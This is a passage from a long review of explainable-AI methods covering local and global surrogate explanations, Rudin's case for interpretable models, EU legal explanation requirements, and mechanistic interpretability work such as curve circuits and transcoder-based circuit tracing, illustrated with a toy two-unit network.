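Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a similar view of local surrogates through a different argument. They think these surrogates are more like scientific models than everyday explanations. Physicists describe a bridge using Newton's laws rather than by tracking its subatomic particles. These laws are accurate enough for most engineering but fail at very large and very small scales. The statistician George Box's maxim that "All models are wrong, but some are useful" also applies to surrogates.

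An approximate model is useful to someone who knows where it works. Mittelstadt and colleagues follow the philosopher Mary Hesse in dividing a model's properties into those that match the thing it represents, those that don't, and those for which nobody knows. Engineers have a good idea of which properties of Newtonian physics belong in which group, but someone who receives a LIME explanation usually has no idea. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore expect most current methods to produce explanations that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

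They illustrate the problem with an example from a review by Tim Miller. Suppose you believe that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you hear that it has three wings, you'll probably assume that it lost one. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it's a fly. To believe that it's a spider, you'd need to hear that it has eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate has to use a single number for how much the wings matter to your belief, but no single number is right, because their importance depends on how many are missing and on the legs.

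This comparison supports Kästner and Crook's second premise, but Mittelstadt and colleagues draw a different lesson from it. They are mainly interested in people who want to understand and contest decisions, and such people rarely ask for a full account of a system. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, they expect one or two relevant causes, and they want to be able to ask follow-up questions. The researchers therefore favour contrastive explanations, which give an alternative input that would have led to a different output. One way to find such an input c is to solve:

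min over c, max over λ of [ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x) ]

Here x is the original input, f is the model, T is the output the person wants, and d measures how far c is from x. The number λ grows until the model's output at c is as close to T as required.

At (0.5, 0.2), the two-unit network outputs 0.3. Suppose someone wants an output of 0.5. If d is ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest input that gives 0.5 is (0.6, 0.1). If d counts how many features change, (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) are both nearer, since each changes only one. All three answers are exact and don't rely on a local approximation. But each is a single point, and it may not be the one the person cares about. If they can't change x2, only (0.7, 0.2) is useful to them.

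The disagreement with Kästner and Crook is therefore partly about whom an explanation is for. Mittelstadt and colleagues have the refused loan applicant in mind rather than the bank. Both sides agree that a local explanation gives no evidence that a model is trustworthy overall.

### Why not use a readable model?

Another response is to stop using models that need explaining. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants people to use models they can read directly, such as short lists of rules. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal, nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

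Rudin's central claim is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it for any case.

This argument works well against short surrogates that cover a model's whole range, but not against every explanation. OpenBox's formulas are exact within their regions, and they come with the regions' boundaries. Explanations have to leave things out, but they can still be completely true. "Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output" is true of the two-unit network and useful to a reader, though nobody could use it in place of the network.

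A better argument, from Rudin, is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose that x2 happens to equal 1 − x1 in all the available data. Then |2·x1 − 1| matches the two-unit network exactly but does not contain x2. A reader would conclude that the network does not use x2, and would be wrong as soon as the two inputs varied separately.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The linear model couldn't show which features COMPAS used. Whether COMPAS's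 results are unfair to Black defendants is a separate question, which people can investigate by comparing outcomes.

Even a correct explanation may leave out what matters. Rudin shows a photo of a husky with two saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network. One map shows the evidence that the photo contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. They don't show how the network uses the parts they highlight. Kästner and Crook cite Rudin on this lack of detail and agree that it is a problem, but they want researchers to investigate opaque models, while Rudin would prefer that people avoid them.

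Rudin's proposal depends on readable models being accurate enough. There is good evidence that they often are for tables of meaningful features:

- A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people entering the information make independent mistakes 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.
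- When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results, and then correct the data, led to much larger improvements.
- Jung and colleagues built a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, which Páez describes. With 165,000 cases to learn from, the checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and did as well as random forests that used 64 features.

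The case is weaker for images and language. Rudin says that computer vision models can be readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that readability is much harder to define there. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many interesting problems have no adequate readable model. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it's opaque. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that a network must reflect the complexity of Go to play it well, no short list of rules will replace it.

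Readable models can also mislead. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't, in general, find correct explanations that have no redundant parts just by looking at a decision tree. In an extreme case, a tree might first test whether an applicant's income is high, then test in both branches whether they have repaid past loans, and approve exactly those who have. An applicant with a high income who follows their path through the tree will think that income helped, though it made no difference. The remedy is to compute formal explanations. But this objection concerns explanations of single predictions, and a reader of the whole tree could spot that both branches are the same.

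### Can a false model give real understanding?

Some philosophers have defended surrogates against the charge that they merely rationalise a network's decisions. They accept that a surrogate computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different answers, but deny that this prevents it from giving people real understanding.

Their analogy is with idealisation in science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted each other, which is false of every gas. Yet a student who learns the law better understands why pressure builds up in a sealed container of gas when it gets hot. Other idealisations are much less realistic. To explain why vampire bats share food with unsuccessful hunters, biologists have modelled an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This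 removes complications that affect real bats, so that the long-term benefit of returning favours becomes visible.

On this view, a LIME explanation is useful for the same reasons. It is simple enough to follow. It gives most features a score of zero, which indicates that they made no important difference. It also leaves out what would happen under drastic changes, which suits a loan applicant who can only make small ones.

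This answers the general objection, since nearly all understanding in physics relies on models that are false in places. It doesn't show that particular surrogates succeed. Chemists know roughly when they can ignore the forces between molecules, but a LIME score of zero is a less reliable sign that a feature can be ignored. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, a feature with a large effect could vanish from the explanation at one kernel width and reappear at another. The defenders argue that the project isn't hopeless in principle, but they acknowledge that methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present.

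Páez doubts that surrogates are idealisations. Some scientific idealisations are temporary simplifications that researchers hope to remove when they have better mathematics or faster computers. Nobody hopes to remove a surrogate's simplifications, since without them it would be the original model. Other idealisations keep the true causes and drop everything that makes no difference. But one model usually has many equally accurate surrogates that use different features and weights, so they can't all have isolated the true causes. Páez concludes that a surrogate's value depends on what it enables a particular user to do.

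That seems a good test, but it doesn't solve the problem of multiple surrogates. Two decision trees might match a medical model's outputs on existing patients equally well, even though only one of them uses smoking. A patient who wants to know whether quitting would change their predicted risk will get different answers from the two trees, and at least one answer will be wrong about the model. A surrogate that people use to decide what to change has to correctly predict how changes would affect the model's output, and matching the model on existing patients doesn't guarantee that.

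The defence from idealisation also leaves Kästner and Crook's argument mostly intact, because it concerns understanding why a decision came out as it did, whereas they want to know how the whole system works. They accept idealisation as a normal way for science to make things intelligible, but would like researchers to idealise the network's internal parts instead of just its outputs.

### Two kinds of understanding

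An explanation of a single decision could include the whole network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) hold that complexity never makes something unexplainable. To explain why a network classified an image as it did, one can list the image's values, all the weights and the steps that lead to the output. For the two-unit network, this would be a short calculation that ends in 0.5.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects this, partly because nobody can verify which parameters the hidden layers are using. That is wrong, at least for anyone who has the network's file. Training could have produced many other sets of parameters with similar results, but people can still read the set it did produce. Páez's stronger objection is the familiar one that someone can have every weight and still not understand how the inputs relate to the output. So an explanation of a single decision can include the whole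 network without producing understanding. For this reason, Páez wants the field to drop the word "explainable" and aim for understanding, which people demonstrate by using a system successfully.

Páez distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why concerns a particular fact, such as why a bank refused a loan. Objectual understanding concerns a whole object, such as the New York subway, and involves knowing its parts, how they depend on each other, and how to use that knowledge to work things out. Local explanations seem to provide understanding-why, and global ones objectual understanding.

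Páez argues that understanding why a model made a single decision depends on understanding the model as a whole. For Páez, as for Hills, understanding why includes being able to answer what-if questions. Local methods let people change an input and see the result, but this gives them only scattered correlations. To reason about cases they haven't tried, they need to know something about how the system works in general.

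For example, the formula x1 − x2 explains the two-unit network's output at (0.7, 0.2) but gives wrong answers when x2 is larger than x1. To avoid this mistake, a person needs to know that the formula then becomes x2 − x1, which is a fact about the whole network.

Páez goes too far in saying that local methods can't provide understanding by themselves. Someone with only a local formula can answer many questions correctly, and with OpenBox they would also know which questions those are. Understanding comes in degrees, and this person has some. But Páez is right that people need to know the limits of a local explanation to use it safely, which requires knowing something beyond the explanation itself.

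A simple global surrogate could supply what explanations of single decisions leave out. Páez's example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest. The forest classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes, and the tree shows patients how factors combine. For instance, lower cholesterol together with less smoking can move someone into the low-risk group. In a user study, people answered more questions about risky groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. But the tree was less accurate than the forest, and Páez acknowledges that surrogates don't provide causal knowledge. The tree describes what would change the forest's prediction, which might not prevent diabetes.

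Páez also insists that researchers should test whether people understand a surrogate before calling it simple. They often skip this step. Of 117 surveyed papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included user studies.

Like Kästner and Crook, Páez holds that explanations of single decisions aren't enough. But the global understanding he recommends is much easier to get than theirs, because it covers how inputs lead to outputs but not how the network's parts produce those outputs. That may be all a patient or doctor needs. It serves the first two tasks of versatile understanding, predicting behaviour on new inputs and saying what would change an output, and it can also help with finding faults. But Páez writes that surrogates are "clearly inadequate" for developers who want to alter the model by intervening in how it computes its results.

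### What the law requires

Kästner and Crook support their third premise by appealing to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Their preprint quotes the Act's 2021 draft, which required overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system. The published version quotes the text that legislators adopted in 2024, which says "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Both the draft and the adopted text also require that overseers be able to monitor the system for unexpected performance and intervene in its operation.

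The change in the Act's wording weakens the appeal to it. Understanding a system fully might well require knowing how it works inside, but someone might learn enough from a good manual to understand its relevant limitations properly. A person overseeing CLIP could know that written labels make it misclassify objects, and cover them up, without knowing about the neurons responsible. Kästner and Crook nonetheless conclude from both texts that a detailed understanding of the system's functional organisation is crucial. Elsewhere in the published paper, they say that fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough and that this fits the Act's demands, which is easier to reconcile with the wording.

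Someone has to discover the limitations before a manual can list them, and mechanistic interpretability may be the best way to discover some of them. But Article 14, as quoted, doesn't require anyone to use that method.

The requirement doesn't apply yet either. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. Leaseurope, an association of European leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

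People affected by a decision have different rights, which already apply. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the judgment, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had failed to provide this information, but the court that had to enforce the finding didn't know what the firm should do in practice.

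Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says that the firm has to explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets prevent this explanation, a court can examine the matter in private. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* describes the result as a person's right to an explanation of how the decision about them was made.

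The customer's right concerns her own case and does not require holistic understanding of the model. Giving her every parameter would exceed what the court asks for and be less useful to her. But a bare list of feature scores might not be enough, because it doesn't explain the procedure or principles behind the decision. A surrogate that reproduced the firm's decisions using different features would be worse, since it would describe a procedure the firm never used.

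## Can local explanations or one global surrogate describe the whole model?

Nobody can read an explanation of every decision a model makes. To describe the whole model, researchers either condense many local explanations or fit one readable surrogate to the model's entire range of inputs. Both approaches omit details of the model, and the two-unit network that computes |x1 − x2| is small enough to show exactly what each one omits.

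### Picking a few explanations to read

The researchers who introduced LIME also proposed a way to choose which explanations to show people, called submodular pick. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person has time for only a few explanations. Their method explains many inputs and puts the coefficients in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. It then gives each feature an importance:

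Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

A word with a coefficient of 1 in nine explanations has an importance of 3, compared with 1 for a word with that coefficient in only one explanation. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of all the features that appear in the set. Finding the set with the most coverage is NP-hard, so the method repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

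In the 2016 experiments, people identified the better newsgroup classifier much more often when submodular pick had chosen the documents than when the choice was random. In the study where people marked words that a classifier shouldn't use, they removed 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random choice, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages.

However, the method ignores the signs of the coefficients. A tight linear explanation of the two-unit network is either x1 − x2 or x2 − x1. Each contains both features, so once the method picks one, the other adds no coverage and the reader might never see it.

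*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing explanations based on how well they predict the model's output. One version of the method looks for the k local formulas that together cover the most data, where a formula covers an input if its error there is below a set tolerance. For the two-unit network, x1 − x2 covers about half of the inputs and x2 − x1 covers the rest, so the method would keep both. The paper reports that as few as five formulas can faithfully approximate a model in many problems.

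But a reader also needs to know when to use each formula. The method assigns each input in the dataset to the formula with the smallest error, which requires knowing the model's output for that input. The list "x1 − x2, x2 − x1" doesn't include a rule for choosing a formula for a new input. A reader could work out that the right one is always the one with the positive result, but finding the rule for five formulas with 20 features each would rarely be so easy.

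### Averaging the scores

An average score for each feature is even shorter than a list of formulas. In the two-unit network, the exact slopes for x1 and x2 are each +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so both average zero. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that neither feature matters.

The usual remedy is to average the absolute values. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) does this by dividing the input space into boxes and fitting a linear formula in each one. A feature's global importance is the average size of its coefficient, weighted by the volume of the boxes. Averaging the exact slopes of the two-unit network this way gives both inputs an importance of 1. But x1 + x2 also has slopes of size 1 everywhere, so it gets the same scores. The averages show that both inputs matter, but not that the network's output depends on the difference between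 them.

Shapley values lose the same information. With the uniform background, each input feature's Shapley value averages exactly zero over all inputs, and its absolute value averages about 0.11.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show how to keep more of the detail. They found a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. One of their models predicted the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features. A bar chart of average absolute Shapley values ranks the features, but it doesn't distinguish strong, rare effects from weak, common ones. A feature that changes the prediction by 2 for only one person in a hundred has the same average as one that changes it by 0.02 for everyone.

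The researchers therefore plotted a dot for every person. The plots showed that many medical measurements had little effect on the predicted risk for most people but a large effect for a few, and these rare large effects always raised the risk. The researchers' explanation was that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

The dots can also suggest interactions between features. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, so the dots for people with that reading were spread out. To measure such interactions, Lundberg and colleagues compute a score for each pair of features as well as for each feature alone. At (0.8, 0.2) in the two-unit network, each input alone gets 0.007 and the pair gets 0.253. These scores correctly show that almost the whole effect comes from the combination of inputs,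 but not that the combination is a difference. Scoring pairs also makes the explanation longer, since 79 features form 3,081 pairs.

Combining local scores can reveal faults that an overall error rate hides. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The model's total error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of how much the "room 6" feature contributed to the error showed clearly when it began. A similar plot led them to a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. This kind of monitoring requires the actual durations, which hospitals have once a procedure is over.

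### Clustering relevance maps

Averaging explanations is especially unhelpful for images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that a network might recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow or wheelhouse. The average of these explanations just highlights the centre of the image.

They group similar explanations instead. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

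Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. At (0.8, 0.2) in the two-unit network, unit A's relevance is the whole output, 0.6. Its inputs contributed 0.8 and −0.2, so those are their relevance scores. At (0.2, 0.8), the scores are −0.2 and 0.8.

SpRAy computes such scores for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and sorts them into clusters. It then measures how well separated the clusters are to pick out the ones a person should look at. In the two-unit network, one cluster would probably be the inputs where x1 is larger and the other those where x2 is larger, a distinction that averaging removes.

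The best-known result concerns a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos. About a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag in a corner, and nobody had noticed that the tag was typical of horses. SpRAy found four clusters among the classifier's explanations for horse photos:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in a portrait photo
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
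- a source tag in a landscape photo

Cutting the tag out of horse photos considerably lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising images, rather than a deep neural network. A deep network that the researchers trained on the same photos relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag had almost no effect on its output. The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps, so SpRAy confirmed this fault rather than discovering it.

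SpRAy did expose a fault in the deep network. The network needed square images, so the software padded the edges of the photos, and the padding on aeroplane photos was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this when they checked the maps by hand. This case is probably the better argument for clustering, since it shows that combining local explanations can reveal a fault nobody had already identified.

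SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, not what the image shows there, so the source tag appears twice in the list of clusters. A person has to look at the photos to recognise that the two clusters have the same cause. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for this, including a web application for browsing the clusters next to the original images. Researchers have used them to identify systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet.

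### Merging local rules

Some local methods explain a decision with a rule, such as "unemployed and asking for at most $10,000, so refuse". Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, combine such rules into a short set that imitates the whole model. The procedure has four steps:

1. It measures how similar two rules are by the cases they apply to. If one rule applies to 60 cases, another to 50, and both to 40 of the same cases, the similarity is 40/70, or 0.57.
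2. It merges the most similar pair into more general rules.
3. It keeps the merged version only if this does not worsen the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
4. When no merge helps any more, it discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

According to Setzu and colleagues, the resulting explanations imitated several models accurately and performed as well as methods that build a global explanation directly. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. A patient reader could get through 50 rules, but might not be able to keep them all in mind.

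The more recent *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) makes merging less dependent on one kind of local explanation by building rules from any local method that identifies the important features. They tested it on 700 models across 14 datasets and found suitable rules for nearly all of them. Being able to switch between local methods is an advantage because different ones work best for different models.

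### Replacing the network with a tree

A global surrogate, such as a decision tree, can be trained on the network's answers without using local explanations. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm soon runs short of data, because each split divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in the 1990s, generates extra inputs and has the network label them, so that every split can rely on a considerable amount of data, according to Setzu and colleagues. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a decision tree from a diabetes model by querying it.

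Distillation is a related approach in which a simple "student" model learns from the outputs of a complicated "teacher". Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used it in 2017 to turn a neural network into a soft decision tree, whose splits are gradual rather than yes/no.

In a toy example from *Understanding surrogate explanations*, a decision tree with seven leaves (final answers) agreed with a two-unit network on 92% of a grid of points. The example shows how steep the trade-off between fidelity and complexity can be, even for a very simple function.

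As the best linear surrogate for this network is the constant 1/3, it explains none of the variance in the output. A tree can do better by cutting the space of inputs into four equal squares, with splits at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5. If both inputs are on the same side of 0.5, the average output is 1/6, and otherwise it is 1/2. Each leaf therefore differs from the overall average by 1/6, which gives a variance of 1/36. The variance of the network's output is 1/18, so the tree explains half of it. More leaves help:

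| Equal square leaves | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 84% |
| 64 | 96% |

The 64-leaf tree imitates the network well, but it is much longer than the network's nine parameters. A reader would also have to infer from the pattern of the leaves that the output is the distance between the inputs.

An algorithm that adds one split at a time may not find the four squares. Splitting x1 at 0.5 explains none of the variance by itself, because the average output is 1/3 on both sides. The best single split is near 0.15 or 0.85 and explains only 3% of the variance. The split at 0.5 helps only when combined with a split on x2, a common difficulty when the effect of one feature depends on another.

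Linear formulas in the leaves work better than constants. With the same four squares, they would explain 87.5% of the variance, because the network is exactly linear in two of them. GLEAMS builds surrogates of this kind and, unlike LIME, shows users the boundaries of each box. However, its boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so some will always straddle the diagonal where the network's formula changes. A tree that could test whether x1 exceeds x2 would match the network perfectly with one split, but only if somebody had thought to include that test.

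GLEAMS also did worse on data with more features. Visani and colleagues checked whether the features with the largest scores in a box were the ones that most affected a neural network's predictions there. GLEAMS's rank correlation was 0.77 on wine data, compared with about 0.5 for LIME and SHAP. It fell to −0.19 on house price data and 0.01 on Parkinson's disease data, which both had more features. They think more sample points would have helped.

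### One surrogate with a different formula for each input

A more recent method, ILLUME, tries to combine the advantages of local and global surrogates. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, first train a neural network to produce a matrix W(x) for each input x. Multiplying x by this matrix gives a short list of new features, z. One global surrogate, either a logistic regression or a decision tree, then learns to predict the original model's decision from z. With a logistic regression, the score for feature j is:

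ψⱼ = Σᵣ βᵣ Wⱼᵣ(x)

The coefficients β are the same for every input, while W(x) varies, so the scores can vary too.

The researchers tested this on artificial classifiers for which they knew the correct scores. The table shows how closely each method's scores matched the correct ones (1 is a perfect match), with the surrogate's accuracy at predicting the classifier's decisions in brackets:

| Features | ILLUME | Plain global logistic regression | LIME | SHAP |
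|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 relevant | 0.588 (87.6%) | 0.275 (78.3%) | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 16 relevant | 0.181 (78.6%) | 0.107 (75.3%) | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 relevant, 48 irrelevant | 0.077 (73.3%) | 0.080 (75.8%) | 0.054 | 0.030 |

ILLUME was clearly the best with four features. With 64 features, no method's scores were very useful, and a plain logistic regression did as well as ILLUME. The plain surrogate's accuracy hardly changed from the first row to the last, but its scores became much worse. This supports Rudin's point that a surrogate can match a model for the wrong reasons.

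On 18 real datasets, ILLUME's scores were almost as stable as LIME's when the input changed slightly, and ranked second to SHAP's on a measure of faithfulness. A method scores higher on that measure when it gives similar explanations for similar predictions, but similar predictions sometimes need different explanations. For example, the two-unit network outputs 0.6 at both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), but the correct slopes at the two points are opposites. The models explained in these tests were all tree ensembles, so the results may not apply to neural networks.

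Once trained, ILLUME was also faster than LIME. It took about 0.005 seconds to explain an input with 16 features, while LIME took 8.3 seconds to explain one with eight.

But ILLUME probably doesn't describe a model globally in a way that people can read. For the two-unit network, W(x) could be (1, −1) when x1 is larger and (−1, 1) when x2 is larger. Then z would equal |x1 − x2|, and the global surrogate would only have to copy it. Most of the useful information would be in the rule for choosing W(x), which ILLUME leaves to another neural network. Readers get a good formula for each input but don't learn why the formula changes between inputs. When the surrogate disagrees with the original model, ILLUME also substitutes the explanation of a similar input on which they agree, so some explanations belong to a different input.

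### What gets lost, and when it matters

Interactions between features are the most obvious loss. Averages remove them unless someone computes scores for pairs or larger groups of features, and trees need many leaves to approximate them. Rare cases also tend to disappear, because a surrogate that is wrong about 1% of inputs can still have 99% fidelity. Someone looking for unusual failures may care about that 1%. GLocalX makes this worse when it discards rules with low fidelity. GLEAMS weights regions by volume, so a small region counts for little no matter how strangely the model behaves there.

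Inputs that nobody has sampled are a harder problem, similar to CLIP's trouble with written labels. Suppose x1 is the temperature of a heated room and x2 that of an unheated one, so x1 is larger in all the available data. Every tight local explanation will be x1 − x2, and so will any sensible combination of them. This formula will match the network perfectly on all the data, but it will give a negative distance when the heating fails and x2 becomes larger.

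TREPAN and GLEAMS reduce this risk by generating their own inputs. This works with two features but soon becomes impractical with more. Most of the generated inputs would also look nothing like real data, so much of the surrogate's limited complexity could go toward fitting cases that never arise.

These losses matter much less when a model has a few meaningful features whose effects are mostly separate. An average then describes nearly every case, a small tree can be accurate, and people can check whether the data covers the combinations of feature values they expect to see. Páez, who defends simple surrogates, assumes that people can interpret the features. He also warns that trees are sensitive to small changes in the data, since a different split near the top changes everything below it.

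Pixels and words don't meet these conditions. One option is to describe the inputs with concepts instead, as *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does for language models that evaluate text. Its local rules list the concepts for and against each decision, and an algorithm then combines and verifies the rules. The explanation is limited by the list of concepts, which may leave out something the model relies on.

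Global surrogates work best when people have the least need for a neural network, because a small, accurate surrogate may make the original model unnecessary. Setzu and colleagues suggest that their merged rules could sometimes replace the model entirely, which is close to what Rudin recommends.

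## Does tracing a network's internal mechanisms give a holistic understanding?

A surrogate that imitates a network's outputs can show what the network does but not how. Kästner and Crook want researchers to look inside the network instead, for the parts that form during training and how they work together. For example, a well-studied part of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, detects curves using about 50,000 of the network's several million parameters.

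### The curve circuit

InceptionV1 was trained only to name what was in a photo, but it developed neurons (units) that respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied ten of them in a single layer. Each responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it.

The researchers first used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they encouraged variety. But the image that produces a neuron's strongest response doesn't show what causes its weaker ones. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. Most of the images with clear curves had produced strong responses.

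The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly and often without an obvious curve. When cases are weighted by response strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, some of which showed up when they visualized what had triggered the neuron. This is plausible, but the 55% figure alone wouldn't rule out a second role for the neuron.

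Drawn images allowed more controlled tests. Some simple curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photos, and colour and brightness made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to check whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. The response grew as they rounded the angles into curves. However, barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes the neuron well but not precisely.

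Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of simpler detectors for lines and edges. Researchers call a group of connected parts like this a circuit. To test their account, they built a small network that used the same method, setting its weights by hand instead of training it. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations in approximately the same way as the originals.

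This is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible label, and it meets Lillicrap and Kording's demand that a description of a network should let people write the network directly. But it covers roughly 1% of a network that is tiny by current standards, and the same approach seemed to fail in the later layers.

### Features instead of neurons

Many neurons in those layers were polysemantic, meaning they responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons.

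Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. The first concept produces the activations (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron responds to two concepts, so neither has a clear meaning by itself. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean that moderate amounts of both the first and second concepts are present, or that only the third is. If most concepts are absent most of the time, the third concept alone is the better guess.

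A sparse autoencoder automates this kind of guess. It is a small extra network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1. It found additional curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covered and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

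Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses sparse features, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer in a working model, while a sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point.

### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used transcoders to follow a language model's computation from the prompt to the next token, in both a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each layer of such a model usually has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of hidden neurons. Both add their results to a running list of numbers for each token.

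The method has six steps.

1. **Train the transcoder.** Its features at layer l are a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·x(l)), where x(l) is the running list at that layer and E(l) is a matrix of trained weights. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Features can contribute to the MLP output of their own layer and every later one, so the prediction for layer l is ŷ(l) = Σ over k ≤ l of D(k→l)·a(k), where each D is another matrix of trained weights. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty for active features.
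2. **Build a replacement model.** The transcoder's predictions take the place of the outputs of all the MLPs, while attention works as before.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps. They freeze both at these values. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. The result is the local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
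4. **Draw an attribution graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value aₛ·w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.
5. **Prune the graph.** Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses 20% of the behaviour it explains.
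6. **Group and test.** Researchers combine similar features by hand, form a hypothesis about what each group does, and change the features in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows several paths that together produce 95. One computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum, with features for values such as "about 92".

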